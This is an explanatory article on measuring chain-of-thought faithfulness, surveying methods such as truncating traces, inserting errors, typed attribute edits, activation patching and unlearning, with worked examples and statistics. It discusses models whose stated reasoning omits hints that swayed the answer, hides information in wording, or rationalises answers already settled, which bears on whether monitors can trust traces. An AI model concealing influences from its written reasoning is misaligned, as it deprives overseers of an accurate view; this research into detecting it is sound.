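# Which parts of a model's stated reasoning affect its answer: chain-of-thought faithfulness by type of content

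## Chains of thought and what it means for a part of one to matter

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. It usually reads like someone working a problem out on paper. Users first got models to write this text by giving them worked examples or telling them to think step by step, and developers now also train models to write it for every question. It often makes the answers more accurate, especially on problems that take several steps. A person or a second model, called a monitor, can also read the text to look for errors or signs of misconduct. Monitoring is useful only if the text has some bearing on what the model goes on to do.

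Here is a made-up example. Mara keeps 4 trays of 6 eggs on the shelf above the sink, 2 of the eggs have cracked, and she cannot sell cracked eggs. How many can she sell? A model might write this chain of thought, or trace for short, and then answer 22:

> I will count all the eggs first and then take away the cracked ones. Mara has 4 trays on the shelf above the sink with 6 eggs in each, so 4 × 6 = 24 eggs. The 2 cracked eggs are not fit to sell. 24 − 2 = 22.

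Even this short trace contains several kinds of content, or attributes. The table gives one example of each, a change someone could make to it, and the answer that would follow if the model accepted the changed text and continued reasoning from it.

| Attribute | Change to the trace | Answer the changed text implies |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "24 eggs" becomes "34 eggs" | 32 |
| Name | "Mara" becomes "Devi" | 22 |
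| Spatial relation | "above the sink" becomes "below the sink" | 22 |
| Negation | "not fit to sell" becomes "fit to sell" | 24 |
| Plan | the first sentence puts the cracked eggs first | 22 |

The right-hand column shows what the text implies, which may differ from what a model does. The model has access to the question while it writes, so after reading "34 eggs" it can multiply 4 by 6 again and still answer 22.

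### Reflecting the computation and affecting the answer

A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition taken from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). The earlier paper also argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible for any real system to meet.

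The other question is whether the text affects the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, call a trace load-bearing to the extent that its words constrain what the model writes next. The term also applies to parts of a trace. A number, for example, is load-bearing if changing it changes the answer. An experimenter can check this by editing the text and seeing what the model then writes. Checking faithfulness is harder because it requires comparing the text with a computation inside the model that nobody sees directly.

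A model's answer can depend on its trace even if the trace isn't faithful. Suppose the egg question came with a note that a professor had guessed 26. A model swayed by the note might write "24 + 2 = 26", never mention the professor, and answer 26. If an experimenter changed the last line to 27 and the model then answered 27, that would show that the answer depends on the trace, but the trace would still omit the note that led the model to 26.

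Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, give a more general account of how this can happen. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who may add one word before each reset. Whatever the person needs later has to go on the board, but much of the thinking is never written down, and the notes may be in a private code. Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term is a sum of products of earlier terms, C_n = Σ C_i·C_(n−1−i), with i running from 0 to n − 1. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 will write 42 next. If the 14 is changed to 15, it will write 44, so the next term depends on the 14, but the list doesn't state the rule. Levy and colleagues then imagine a program that adds ten to every number it writes down and subtracts ten whenever it reads one. It writes 11, 11, 12,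 15, 24 and depends on every one of these numbers, but a reader who takes them at face value will mistake them for the values the program is using.

A written step can also describe a model's computation accurately without affecting its answer, at least in principle. A model could multiply 4 by 6 and subtract 2 internally, then write out those steps. If the written 24 were changed to 34, the model would still answer 22, because it did not use the written figure. Lanham and colleagues make the same point about post-hoc reasoning, which is written after the answer is already settled. They say there is less reason to trust such reasoning, but it may still describe the computation correctly.

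Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put the distinction into symbols. Write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer. They require three things of a faithful trace:

- Sufficiency: the uncertainty left about the answer once one has read the trace, H(A | C), is low.
- Completeness: the prompt tells one almost nothing more about the answer once one has the trace, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
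- Necessity: changing C changes A.

Calling part of a trace load-bearing means only that it is necessary. The professor's guess is an example of a failure of completeness, because it was in the prompt and affected the answer, but the trace never mentioned it. Jia and colleagues point out that a trace can be necessary and still omit prompt information that matters, and that establishing necessity requires an intervention rather than just reading transcripts.

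In measurements by Jia and colleagues, the properties did not always rank models the same way. On questions where a hint had changed the model's answer, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces, against 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Yet blocking the answer's access to the trace shifted Qwen's answers less. Jia and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the blocking measure, which is plausible because a second measure of necessity, based on gradients, ranked the models as they expected. Still, the result is a reason not to treat how much a model discloses as a sign of how much it depends on what it wrote.

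### The first whole-trace tests

In 2023 Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, measured how much a model's answers depend on its traces. They used a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and eight multiple-choice tests covering science, algebra, logic and general knowledge. For each question they collected 100 traces, which averaged four sentences. They then altered the traces in four ways, each to test a different way a trace might mislead.

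The simplest test was to stop the trace after each sentence in turn and immediately ask the model for an answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the other four did not change it. Low agreement between early and final answers therefore counts against the reasoning being post-hoc.

They also inserted mistakes by having a separate model rewrite one sentence to contain an error, then letting the original model continue from there. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The altered sentence replaced 24% with 20%. The model multiplied 20% by 30%, got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. A changed answer like this is evidence that the model was not ignoring the trace.

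Another test checked whether a model might hide useful information in its choice of words or punctuation. A second model, which could not see the question, paraphrased the beginning of the trace. Accuracy barely changed on almost all the tasks, so the trace's benefit probably did not come from its exact phrasing.

Last, they replaced the whole trace with rows of dots. This tested whether a trace helps only because a longer text gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of the text's content. The dots did not improve accuracy. However, *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that some recent large models do answer better after meaningless filler.

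Reliance on the trace varied widely between tasks. The two reliance scores in the table below summarise how often the answer changed, across all the places where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake. A score of zero would mean that the answer never changed.

| Task | Reliance, trace cut short | Reliance, mistake inserted | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
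| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Except on TruthfulQA, the model relies more on its trace for tasks it does worse on without one. Reliance doesn't follow how much the trace improves accuracy, since the trace added one point on LogiQA, yet reliance was higher only on AQuA. Lanham and colleagues suggested that doing badly without a trace might explain the reliance. They also noted another possible explanation, that algebra and logic problems make it clearer which answer the stated reasoning leads to.

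They also compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, how often the answer with a trace matched the answer without one. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, which suggested that larger models rely on their traces less. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three other model families and found that weak models tend to pick the same letter whatever the options say, which inflates how often their two answers match. After they corrected for this, the score correlated closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74), and they doubted that it measured faithfulness at all.

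The size trend reverses on tasks that models cannot do without writing out steps. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had models track four lettered boxes through a series of swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a different valid one. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, continued correctly from the replacement 16–18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97–100% of the time. Without written steps, all the capable models performed at chance on problems with four or more swaps. Part of the trend is due to competence, since a model that loses track of the boxes cannot follow an edit either, but the trend remained when Xin counted only problems whose steps the model had got right before the edit.

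None of these scores can be used as a measure of faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared a range of automatic scores, computed from model behaviour, with human labels of which traces were faithful. The scores did somewhat better than chance when the model's answer was correct, but none did detectably better than chance when it was wrong. Wrong answers accounted for 69% of the traces that people had labelled unfaithful.

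### What a single score leaves out

A score for a whole trace or a whole model is an average of things that can differ greatly. Models, for example, differ from one another. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models step by step. The general-purpose models mostly scored below 18% on whether individual steps were needed, while models trained by reinforcement learning to reason scored higher.

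Steps within a single trace also differ in how much they affect the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped traces after every step, let the model finish 50 times from each point, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model checked its work twice in nearly the same words. One check didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other found a sign error in a point's position and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. For one small model, only 1.8% of steps shifted the chance by more than ten percentage points. The method misses some steps that matter. If a model would write a necessary step nearly every time, writing it barely changes the chance of reaching the answer, although corrupting it might well change the answer.

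A single step also contains several kinds of content. "Mara has 4 trays on the shelf above the sink with 6 eggs in each" contains a name, two numbers and a spatial relation. Suppose that, over many traces like this one, changing a number changes the answer 80% of the time and changing a name never does. An experimenter who makes 100 edits, half to numbers and half to names, will report that the answer changed 40% of the time, which is not the rate for either kind of edit. With 90 number edits and 10 name edits the figure is 72%, and with the proportions reversed it is 8%, even though the model and its traces are the same. Lanham and colleagues let the model that wrote their mistakes determine the mixture, so we can't tell from their scores which kinds of content the answers depended on.

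*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023), an early study from linguistics, scored the parts of a chain of thought separately. Models had to transform sentences, for example from past to present tense, after first writing out the grammar as a few lines of program code. For "Your peacocks that admired the raven remembered your vulture", this trace should list "peacocks" as the subject of both verbs. The researchers checked whether the nouns in the trace appeared in the answer, whether each verb kept the subject that the trace had given it, and whether the verb agreed with that subject in number ("peacocks admire", not "admires"). In a companion task, turning statements into questions, they checked whether the answer kept the main subject named in the trace. Models that analysed the sentences more accurately also followed their analysis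 more closely (a rank correlation of 0.87).

Mueller and colleagues called this agreement faithfulness, but it is weaker than either property described above. They did not edit the traces, and an answer can agree with a trace because the model took both from the same sentence. In a side experiment that came closer to a causal test, they replaced labels such as "main_subject" in the prompt's worked examples with invented words like "wug" and "dax". Accuracy fell from 97% to 76% for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained partly on program code, but only from 97% to 96% for GPT-4, so the labels mattered much more to the first model on the same task.

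Researchers test whether a model's answer depends more on some attributes of its trace than on others by changing one attribute at a time and counting how often the answer changes. It is harder to tell whether the attribute itself causes the difference. Numbers might matter more than names only because they tend to appear in problems the model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning, and Jia and Mu found that task difficulty accounted for far more of the variation in their results than the type of edit did. The egg trace has the same ambiguity, because the model can reread "Mara" in the question, whereas 24 appears nowhere until the model works it out.

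## How to test one kind of content at a time

A typed edit changes one attribute of a trace and leaves the rest as it was. Here is another made-up question, chosen because a change to a name, a number or a direction would each lead to a different answer:

> The numbers on a row of fence posts rise from west to east. Ana starts at post 10 and walks 3 posts east. Ben starts at post 20 and walks 5 posts west. Where does Ana end up?

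A model might write this trace and answer 13:

> I need to find where Ana ends up. She starts at post 10 and walks 3 posts east. East means higher numbers, so 10 + 3 = 13.

### Making the edit

The first step is to mark which words carry which attribute. A part-of-speech tagger will find most numbers and proper names. It is less useful for direction words such as "east", which it tags like any other noun or adverb, and for plans that take up a whole sentence, so a person or another model has to mark those.

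Next, before running anything, the experimenter chooses an edit and works out the answer it implies. If "3 posts east" becomes "4 posts east", the answer should be 14. If "east" becomes "west", it should be 7, and if Ben replaces Ana in the first sentence, it should be 15. *VisualFLIP* (2026), which tests models on edited images, has a planning template that would work for text too. It has fields for the category of the change (a count, a property, a spatial relation or a piece of logic), the object to change, the new correct answer, what must stay the same, and why no smaller change would work.

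It is easiest to work out what answer a trace implies when a fixed rule determines the answer from the trace. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks of this kind. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking a list of weighted items true or false, so flipping an item changes the grade by a known amount.

The replacement should fit the sentence and be about as long as the original, because an odd sentence might change the answer by itself. As a control, the experimenter also rewords the trace without changing its meaning, for example by turning "walks 3 posts east" into "goes 3 posts to the east". *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) calls this a placebo edit.

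The size of a numerical change seems to matter little. Jia and Mu added one to a number, doubled it, or doubled it and added three, and the share of wrong answers varied by at most four percentage points on each of two arithmetic tasks. The position of the edit matters more. Across all their edits, the model carried the error through to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time when the edit was a quarter of the way into the trace, and 22.5% when it was three quarters of the way in. Names often appear early in a trace and calculated results late, so an experimenter who doesn't compare edits at similar positions could overestimate the importance of names.

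A trace may also state the same thing more than once, and then every copy has to change. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study of three-digit addition, provides the strongest evidence for this. It tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. When the model adds 111 and 435, its trace includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". Because 511 appears twice, an experimenter can change either copy or both to 611 and check whether the next sum becomes 641. Over 256 problems of this form, the model followed the edit 9.4% of the time when only the first copy changed and 21.1% when only the second did. When both changed, it followed the edit every time, even though the edit made the first sum wrong.

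### Letting the model continue

After making the edit, the experimenter deletes the rest of the trace and lets the model continue from there. Otherwise, the later step "10 + 3 = 13" would still be in the model's context. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also corrupts one step and removes all the later ones.

The alternative is to show the model the edited trace in a new turn and ask for an answer. Jia and Mu avoid this because a new turn lets the model go back to the question and solve it afresh. Somov and colleagues prompted their models again after each edit, and some of their results look as if the models did this. When asked to trace a short computer program, Qwen3-235B gave an output that matched its own trace 74% of the time. After a variable in the trace was edited, it gave the output that the edited trace implied only 17% of the time.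 The program and its input were still in the prompt, and a model this capable could often work out the output without the trace.

Having the model continue from the edited reasoning makes it less likely to start over, but it still can, because the question is still in its context. A new turn can also be the right choice for a test. For example, a teacher might correct one item in a model's marking list, ask for a new grade in the next turn, and want to know whether the grade will reflect the correction. Somov and colleagues found that models followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them, so tests that only insert errors may make a model look easier to correct than it is.

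A test can also require the answer immediately after the edited step, as *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) does. This prevents the model from correcting the edit in writing, but also from working through its consequences. The study measures a step's effect by adding small random offsets to its numbers and checking whether the answer stays the same. It reports the result as a property of the whole step, although the edit changes only the numbers.

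A full continuation shows how the model reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Jia and Mu sort continuations into three outcomes. In silent bypass, the model ignores the edited step and still reaches the original answer. In self-correction, it says the step is wrong and repairs it. In error propagation, it continues from the step to a wrong answer. They used a second model to sort the continuations, and how it divided them between bypass and self-correction changed greatly with the instructions it was given.

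### Two ways to count

The simpler measure is sensitivity. For an attribute *a*, such as direction,

**Sensitivity of *a* = P(answer changes after an edit to *a*) − P(answer changes after a rewording)**

The second term accounts for the fact that answers sometimes change for reasons unrelated to the attribute. Any disturbance to a trace can lead a model to reason differently.

The other measure counts only changes to the answer that the edit implies:

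**Flip-to-target rate of *a* = P(answer equals the one implied by the edit to *a*)**

Counting only answers that match the edit's target is stricter than counting any change, because an answer can change in many ways without matching the target. If "east" becomes "west" and the model answers 12, the edit has disturbed the answer, but there is no evidence that the model used the new direction. If it had, we would expect 7. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) use the flip-to-target rate for this reason in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* They point out that a drop in performance shows that some words matter, but not that the specific content of a step affected the answer.

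The flip-to-target rate can still be higher than the sensitivity, because no rewording rate is subtracted from it. It can also be measured only with edits that imply a new answer, which rules out the change from "Mara" to "Devi" in the egg trace.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an experimenter has 100 traces, each for a different question like Ana's. The experimenter makes four edits to each trace, each on a separate copy: a number edit, a name edit, a direction edit and a rewording. The results below are invented.

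| Treatment | Answer changed | Answer was the implied one | Sensitivity, in points (95% interval) | Flip-to-target rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 70 | 58 | 64 (54 to 74) | 58% (48 to 67) |
| Name | 30 | 9 | 24 (15 to 33) | 9% (5 to 16) |
| Direction | 28 | 25 | 22 (13 to 31) | 25% (18 to 34) |
| Rewording | 6 | – | – | – |

The interval for sensitivity has to allow for the fact that the edit and the rewording were applied to the same traces. Take the name edits. Of the 30 answers that changed, suppose 4 also changed after the rewording. That leaves b = 26 traces where only the edit changed the answer and c = 2 where only the rewording did. The sensitivity is (26 − 2)/100 = 0.24, and its standard error is

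√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(28 − 5.76) / 100 ≈ 0.047

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.15 to 0.33. The other two rows assume the same overlap of 4.

For the flip-to-target rate p, the table uses the Wilson interval, which Jia and Mu also use for their rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval gives sensible results for rates near zero. With no flips in 100 traces, the usual textbook interval would have zero width, even though 100 traces can't prove that flips never happen.

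Names and directions look about equally important here by sensitivity, but their flip-to-target rates are quite different. When a direction edit changed this imaginary model's answer, the new answer was nearly always the one the edit implied. Name edits that changed the answer usually led to some other answer. For example, the model might have combined Ana's starting post with Ben's walk and answered 5.

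Real experiments often use several traces or edits from the same question, and those results are not independent, so the confidence interval should come from resampling whole questions. Pan and Pan do this for their arithmetic problems, with 10,000 resamples.

They also show that it matters which traces an experimenter counts. Many studies keep only the traces that led to a correct answer. Jia and Mu kept 7,691 of 11,390 on this basis, together with a minimum number of steps. To see what such a filter does, Pan and Pan built arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value in each, and had a program recompute the answer. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gave the recomputed answer for 50.7% of 1,000 problems. Among the problems whose original version it had solved, the figure was 58.1%. The gap is always equal to

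Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where A is 1 if the model gives the answer implied by the edit, and C is 1 if it solved the original problem. It disappears only if the two are uncorrelated. All four models that made any mistakes showed a positive gap, though in two the interval included zero. Pan and Pan posed each version as a separate problem and didn't edit traces the model had written, so the size of the gap may not carry over. The formula does, and it is a reason to make every typed edit on the same set of traces. If number edits came from a filtered set and name edits from an unfiltered one, part of the difference between them would come from the filter.

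### When the answer does not change

In the invented example, 72 direction edits did not change the answer. The model may not have used the direction in those traces, but there are at least three other explanations, and each needs its own control.

| Explanation | In Ana's question | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not use the content | It had settled on 13 before reading "west" | Rule out the explanations below, then look for an effect with activation patching |
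| It got the content from somewhere else | It reread "east" in the question | Remove the other source, or edit something that appears only in the trace |
| It detected the error and repaired it | It wrote "wait, she walks east" | Read the continuation, or ask for the answer at once |
| The edit was irrelevant to the task | The edit was to Ben's direction | Make the same edit in the question and see whether the answer changes |

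It is easy to accidentally edit content that is irrelevant to the task. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in reasoning traces for true-or-false logic problems and object-counting problems, the changes mostly did not affect the model's answers. They concluded that such edits corrupt the calculation only when the task is arithmetic. A small effect from changing numbers on a logic test is therefore weak evidence of how numbers affect answers in general.

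Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane built their problems out of invented words so that a model could not recall the facts from training. The prompt still contained the original facts, so the model could in principle look them up again.

A low flip-to-target rate can also mean that the model used the edited content but got the remaining work wrong. Somov and colleagues tested this by letting the model pass its marking list to an external tool that did the calculation. The failure to follow edits then largely disappeared. So for at least some of these tasks, the model had trouble getting from the list to the answer rather than reading the list.

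### Deletion, patching and unlearning

An experimenter could delete the attribute instead of substituting another value, as researchers do when they prune traces by token category. Deletion needs no replacement and works on any text, but it implies no new answer, so the experimenter can measure sensitivity but not a flip-to-target rate. Deletion also tends to leave broken sentences, such as "walks posts east", and a model may fill in the missing 3 from the question.

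Activation patching changes the model's internal values without changing the words. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane gave two small Qwen3 models chains of two to six facts to follow. For each step, they prepared a second version of the problem with one fact changed so that the step had a different result. They ran the second version, saved the internal values at the words stating that step, and inserted them at the corresponding words in the original run. If the final answer depended on that step, it should have switched to the second version's answer.

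Their controls would suit most experiments of this kind. Inserting the values at a random place in the 4-billion-parameter model produced the target answer about 10% of the time, so even the strict measure has a background rate. Inserting them after the model had answered never changed anything. Patching the original fact in the prompt, rather than the step in the trace, produced the target answer 83% of the time, which is roughly the most that patching could achieve. Plain text edits on the same problems produced the target answer somewhat more often than patches to the trace did.

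Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, change the model itself, whereas text edits and patches affect only one run. They object that after a text edit, the model may still hold the deleted information in its weights and reconstruct it. They take one step from a trace and retrain the model to make that step's content words (its nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and numbers) less likely, while keeping its predictions steady on steps from other traces. Then they ask both the original and the retrained model to answer without a reasoning trace.

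Two checks tell them whether the retraining worked as intended. Efficacy is the proportional drop in the probability of the target step:

E = (p_before(step) − p_after(step)) / p_before(step)

Specificity is the share of answers to 20 other questions that stay the same after unlearning. It was about 95% or higher throughout, and general exam scores barely moved. A trace counts as faithful if at least one of its steps changes the answer when unlearned on its own. A finer score for each step measures how much unlearning it lowers the probability of the original answer, p(answer | original model) − p(answer | retrained model).

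Tutek and colleagues tested four models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without a trace. The share of traces that counted as faithful ranged from 22% to 86% across the 20 combinations of model and question set. In 15 of them, unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake into the text. With Llama-3-8B on a set of science questions, unlearning changed 39.6% of answers, compared with 16.2% for inserting a mistake. People's ratings of how well each step supported the answer barely correlated with the finer score (0.15).

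An unchanged answer after retraining is as ambiguous as one after a text edit. The retraining may have missed the relevant knowledge, the model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the trace may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound, provided that a valid intervention caused the changes they see.

That condition is in doubt. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-3-8B with four of the question sets. Unlearning a real step changed the answer in 36.3% of cases on average, compared with 22.1% for an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one case, the model stopped choosing eyeglasses as an object that refracts light after unlearning a sentence about things taking decades to decompose. Unlearning the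 real step with its words shuffled changed the answer in 24.7% of cases, so much of the effect could come from losing the vocabulary rather than the claim. The gap between the real step and either control was much smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model.

Unlearning also tests something different from the typed edit. The model never sees its trace when it gives the final answer, so unlearning tests whether the trace describes knowledge the model relies on. That bears on faithfulness, but it cannot show that the written words affect the answer. Unlearning would also be hard to confine to one attribute, because a model that has unlearned "east" in one sentence may handle the word differently everywhere.

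### How the intervention changed the result in three-digit addition

Kang and colleagues tested the same 256 traces in several ways. To make the traces comparable, they put them into a fixed format so that only the numbers differed. They first changed one number at a time and checked the next result. Averaged over five steps, the model produced the number implied by the edit 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from a few words earlier, it gave the edited number about half the time and the original number the other half.

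Kang and colleagues then let the model continue freely after the edit and read 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73%, the model openly corrected the error, and in 3% it followed the error to a wrong answer. In 10%, it added an extra step that brought the sum back to the right value, such as turning a mistaken "252 + 500" into "252 + 500 − 325". In 13%, it reached a wrong total and then stated the right one. A score based on the final answer would count these last two groups and the open corrections alike as unchanged answers. Kang and colleagues read the last two groups as the model justifying an answer it already had. They are less sure about the open corrections, since a model that already had the total could also write "wait" when the text stopped matching it.

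The model seldom followed the edits, possibly because it detects a mismatch early in its processing and then relies less on the edited number. Kang and colleagues checked this in two ways, using the second addition in each trace. First, they patched the number's internal values at different layers, the successive stages through which a model processes each word. Patches to layers 5 to 19 mostly led the model to produce the number implied by the edit, while patches to earlier or later layers mostly left the original number.

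The second check controlled the model's attention, the weights that set how much it draws on each earlier word. While the model read the edited traces, its attention was fixed to patterns recorded from 20 unedited problems. It then followed the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. With patterns from edited problems, it followed the edit 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention did not by itself cause the increase.

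So the same written number looked mostly unimportant or mostly important depending on the method. In the earlier test, changing both copies of the number in plain text gave 100% for this same step, so the model was probably reacting in part to a contradiction created by editing only one copy. Within a single run, the original and the edited result also often both had appreciable probability, so many steps can't be classed simply as "used" or "unused".

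These experiments cover one easy task and mainly one model, and most other steps showed the pattern less strongly. Freezing attention also creates an unnatural condition. Still, the finding complicates comparisons between attributes. A model can compare a sum with the numbers around it, but it may have nothing to compare a name with. If it detects edited numbers more readily than edited names, text edits will understate how much it relies on unedited numbers.

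### Measuring dependence without inserting an error

A measure that leaves the wording intact would avoid triggering this kind of repair. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) propose one for single steps. A capable model first reads the trace and lists, for each step, the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. For instance, the last step in Ana's trace follows from the sentence before it. The paper calls the resulting map of support between steps the semantic graph.

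They then compare the model's word-by-word predictions for the step in three conditions: with all the earlier steps in view, with only the supporting steps, and with only the question. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. For step *i*, summing over its words,

- D₁ = Σ KL(predictions given all earlier steps ‖ predictions given supporting steps only)
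- D₂ = Σ KL(predictions given supporting steps only ‖ predictions given the question only)
- Unfaithfulness of step *i* = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₂ is the influence of the steps that are supposed to matter, and D₁ is the extra influence of all the others. If D₁ were 0.2 and D₂ were 0.8, the step would score 20%. The final answer gets a score the same way, and summing D₁ and D₂ over all the steps and the final answer gives a score for the whole trace.

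To test whether the scores respond to hidden influences, Liu and colleagues gave models private information and told them not to mention it. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they told Qwen3-30B that an expert had endorsed its original answer. The answer score rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, but the whole-trace score did not rise. When the private information was an outline of the reasoning, the whole-trace score rose instead, from 17.7% to 18.9% on MATH and from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that require linking several facts. In both cases the expected score rose, though sometimes only slightly. In every model, answer scores were also higher when the answer was more uncertain, but they had no consistent relation to whether it was correct.

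Three models agreed on most of the links in the graph, so the choice of model for drawing it made little difference. The layout of the trace had a larger effect. When Qwen3-30B could write its MATH solutions without a prescribed step format, the starting score for the answer was 9.2% instead of 3.1%. Scores from traces with different layouts are therefore hard to compare.

The measure has two limitations for comparing attributes. It treats each step as a unit, so it cannot show whether a later step relied on the "3" or the "east" in "walks 3 posts east". It is also a ratio, so it shows how a step's dependence on earlier text is distributed, but not how large that dependence is. If a model worked everything out from the question and barely used its earlier steps, D₁ and D₂ would both be close to zero, but the score could still be low.

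## Numbers and symbols in mathematical reasoning

Arithmetic is the easiest subject in which to test whether a model uses what it writes, because an edited number usually implies an exact new answer. Written numbers are also likely to affect the answer, because the model can use an intermediate result in later steps instead of working it out again.

### Written results as working memory

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single digits. It produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how much it can calculate per token. Suppose it works out 4 × 6 partway up the stack. It can use that internal value when processing later tokens, but only in higher layers, so fewer layers are left for further calculation. If the model writes "24", the number becomes input to the first layer, and every layer is available for the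 next step.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) compares the text so far to a tape in a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Later computation can read the tape but does not have to use what is on it.

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, looked for this kind of memory in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Each problem required the model to find b by adding or subtracting two digits, then find a by adding or subtracting b and a third digit. A typical trace was "b = 5, a = 6". At the written digit 5, Merin replaced the part of the model's internal values that encodes b with the same part from another problem. This changed a in 81% of pairs of problems, while replacing a random part never did. Merin points out that this result is close to guaranteed because the replacement was made at the digit itself. It still confirms that the model reads b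 from there four tokens later.

The more informative comparison is Merin's test without a trace, in which the model did not carry b forward on its own. If it had worked out b silently and carried it forward, b should have been somewhere in the internal values between the equation for b and the answer. Merin replaced all of those values, at five positions and every layer, with values from another problem. In only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, the answer changed to the one that the other problem's b would give. Replacing the values at one of the original digits changed the answer in 88–90% of pairs, so the method can detect a number that the model uses. In a further test, the replacement gave the other problem's final answer 8% of the time, so the model may sometimes begin to work out the answer just before writing it.

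Replacing the model's whole internal state at the end of the prompt made no difference to the answer, even though a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a value from that state, could identify b there up to 58% of the time. Probing alone would have suggested a different conclusion, but it is a weaker method because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. This probe may have reconstructed b from traces of the two digits that determine it.

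### Replacing values in multiplication and grid problems

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) test the memory account most directly in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They propose that a model uses the values in its trace like variables in a program, storing a value, reading it later, and getting a different result if someone changes it in between.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on two tasks. One was long multiplication, with a trace that gives every digit and carry. To multiply 8493 by 7, for example, the model starts with 3 × 7 = 21 and writes "digit 1, carry 2". The other task was to find the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The trace for this task is a second grid, in which each cell holds the best total for reaching that point:

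best total at a cell = the cell's number + the larger of the best totals above it and to its left

If the top-left corner of the grid has 15, 5 in the first row and 41, 61 in the second, the corresponding values in the trace are 15, 20 and 56, 117. The last value is 61 plus the larger of 20 and 56. Each value depends on at most two earlier ones, so a model that has written them down doesn't have to reconsider the whole path.

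The model's accuracy was nearly perfect with these traces, but without them the model began to struggle when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. Zhu and colleagues then trained the model on multiplication traces with the words removed, so that "3*1=3, digit 3, carry 0" became "3*1 3 0". Accuracy hardly changed, and on some problem sizes it improved. This is good evidence that the numbers and symbols were enough for this task, but weak evidence about words in general, because the words here were labels that appeared in the same places in every trace. The model could learn from position alone which number was the carry.

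The numbers didn't have to be written in ordinary digits either. In another version, Zhu and colleagues replaced each written value with a single vector (a list of numbers) that the model could produce and read back. The vector had ten slots for each digit of the value, with a 1 in the slot for the right digit and zeros in the others. Multiplication accuracy was almost the same as with full traces. On four-by-five grids, where the values were larger, accuracy fell by 9%.

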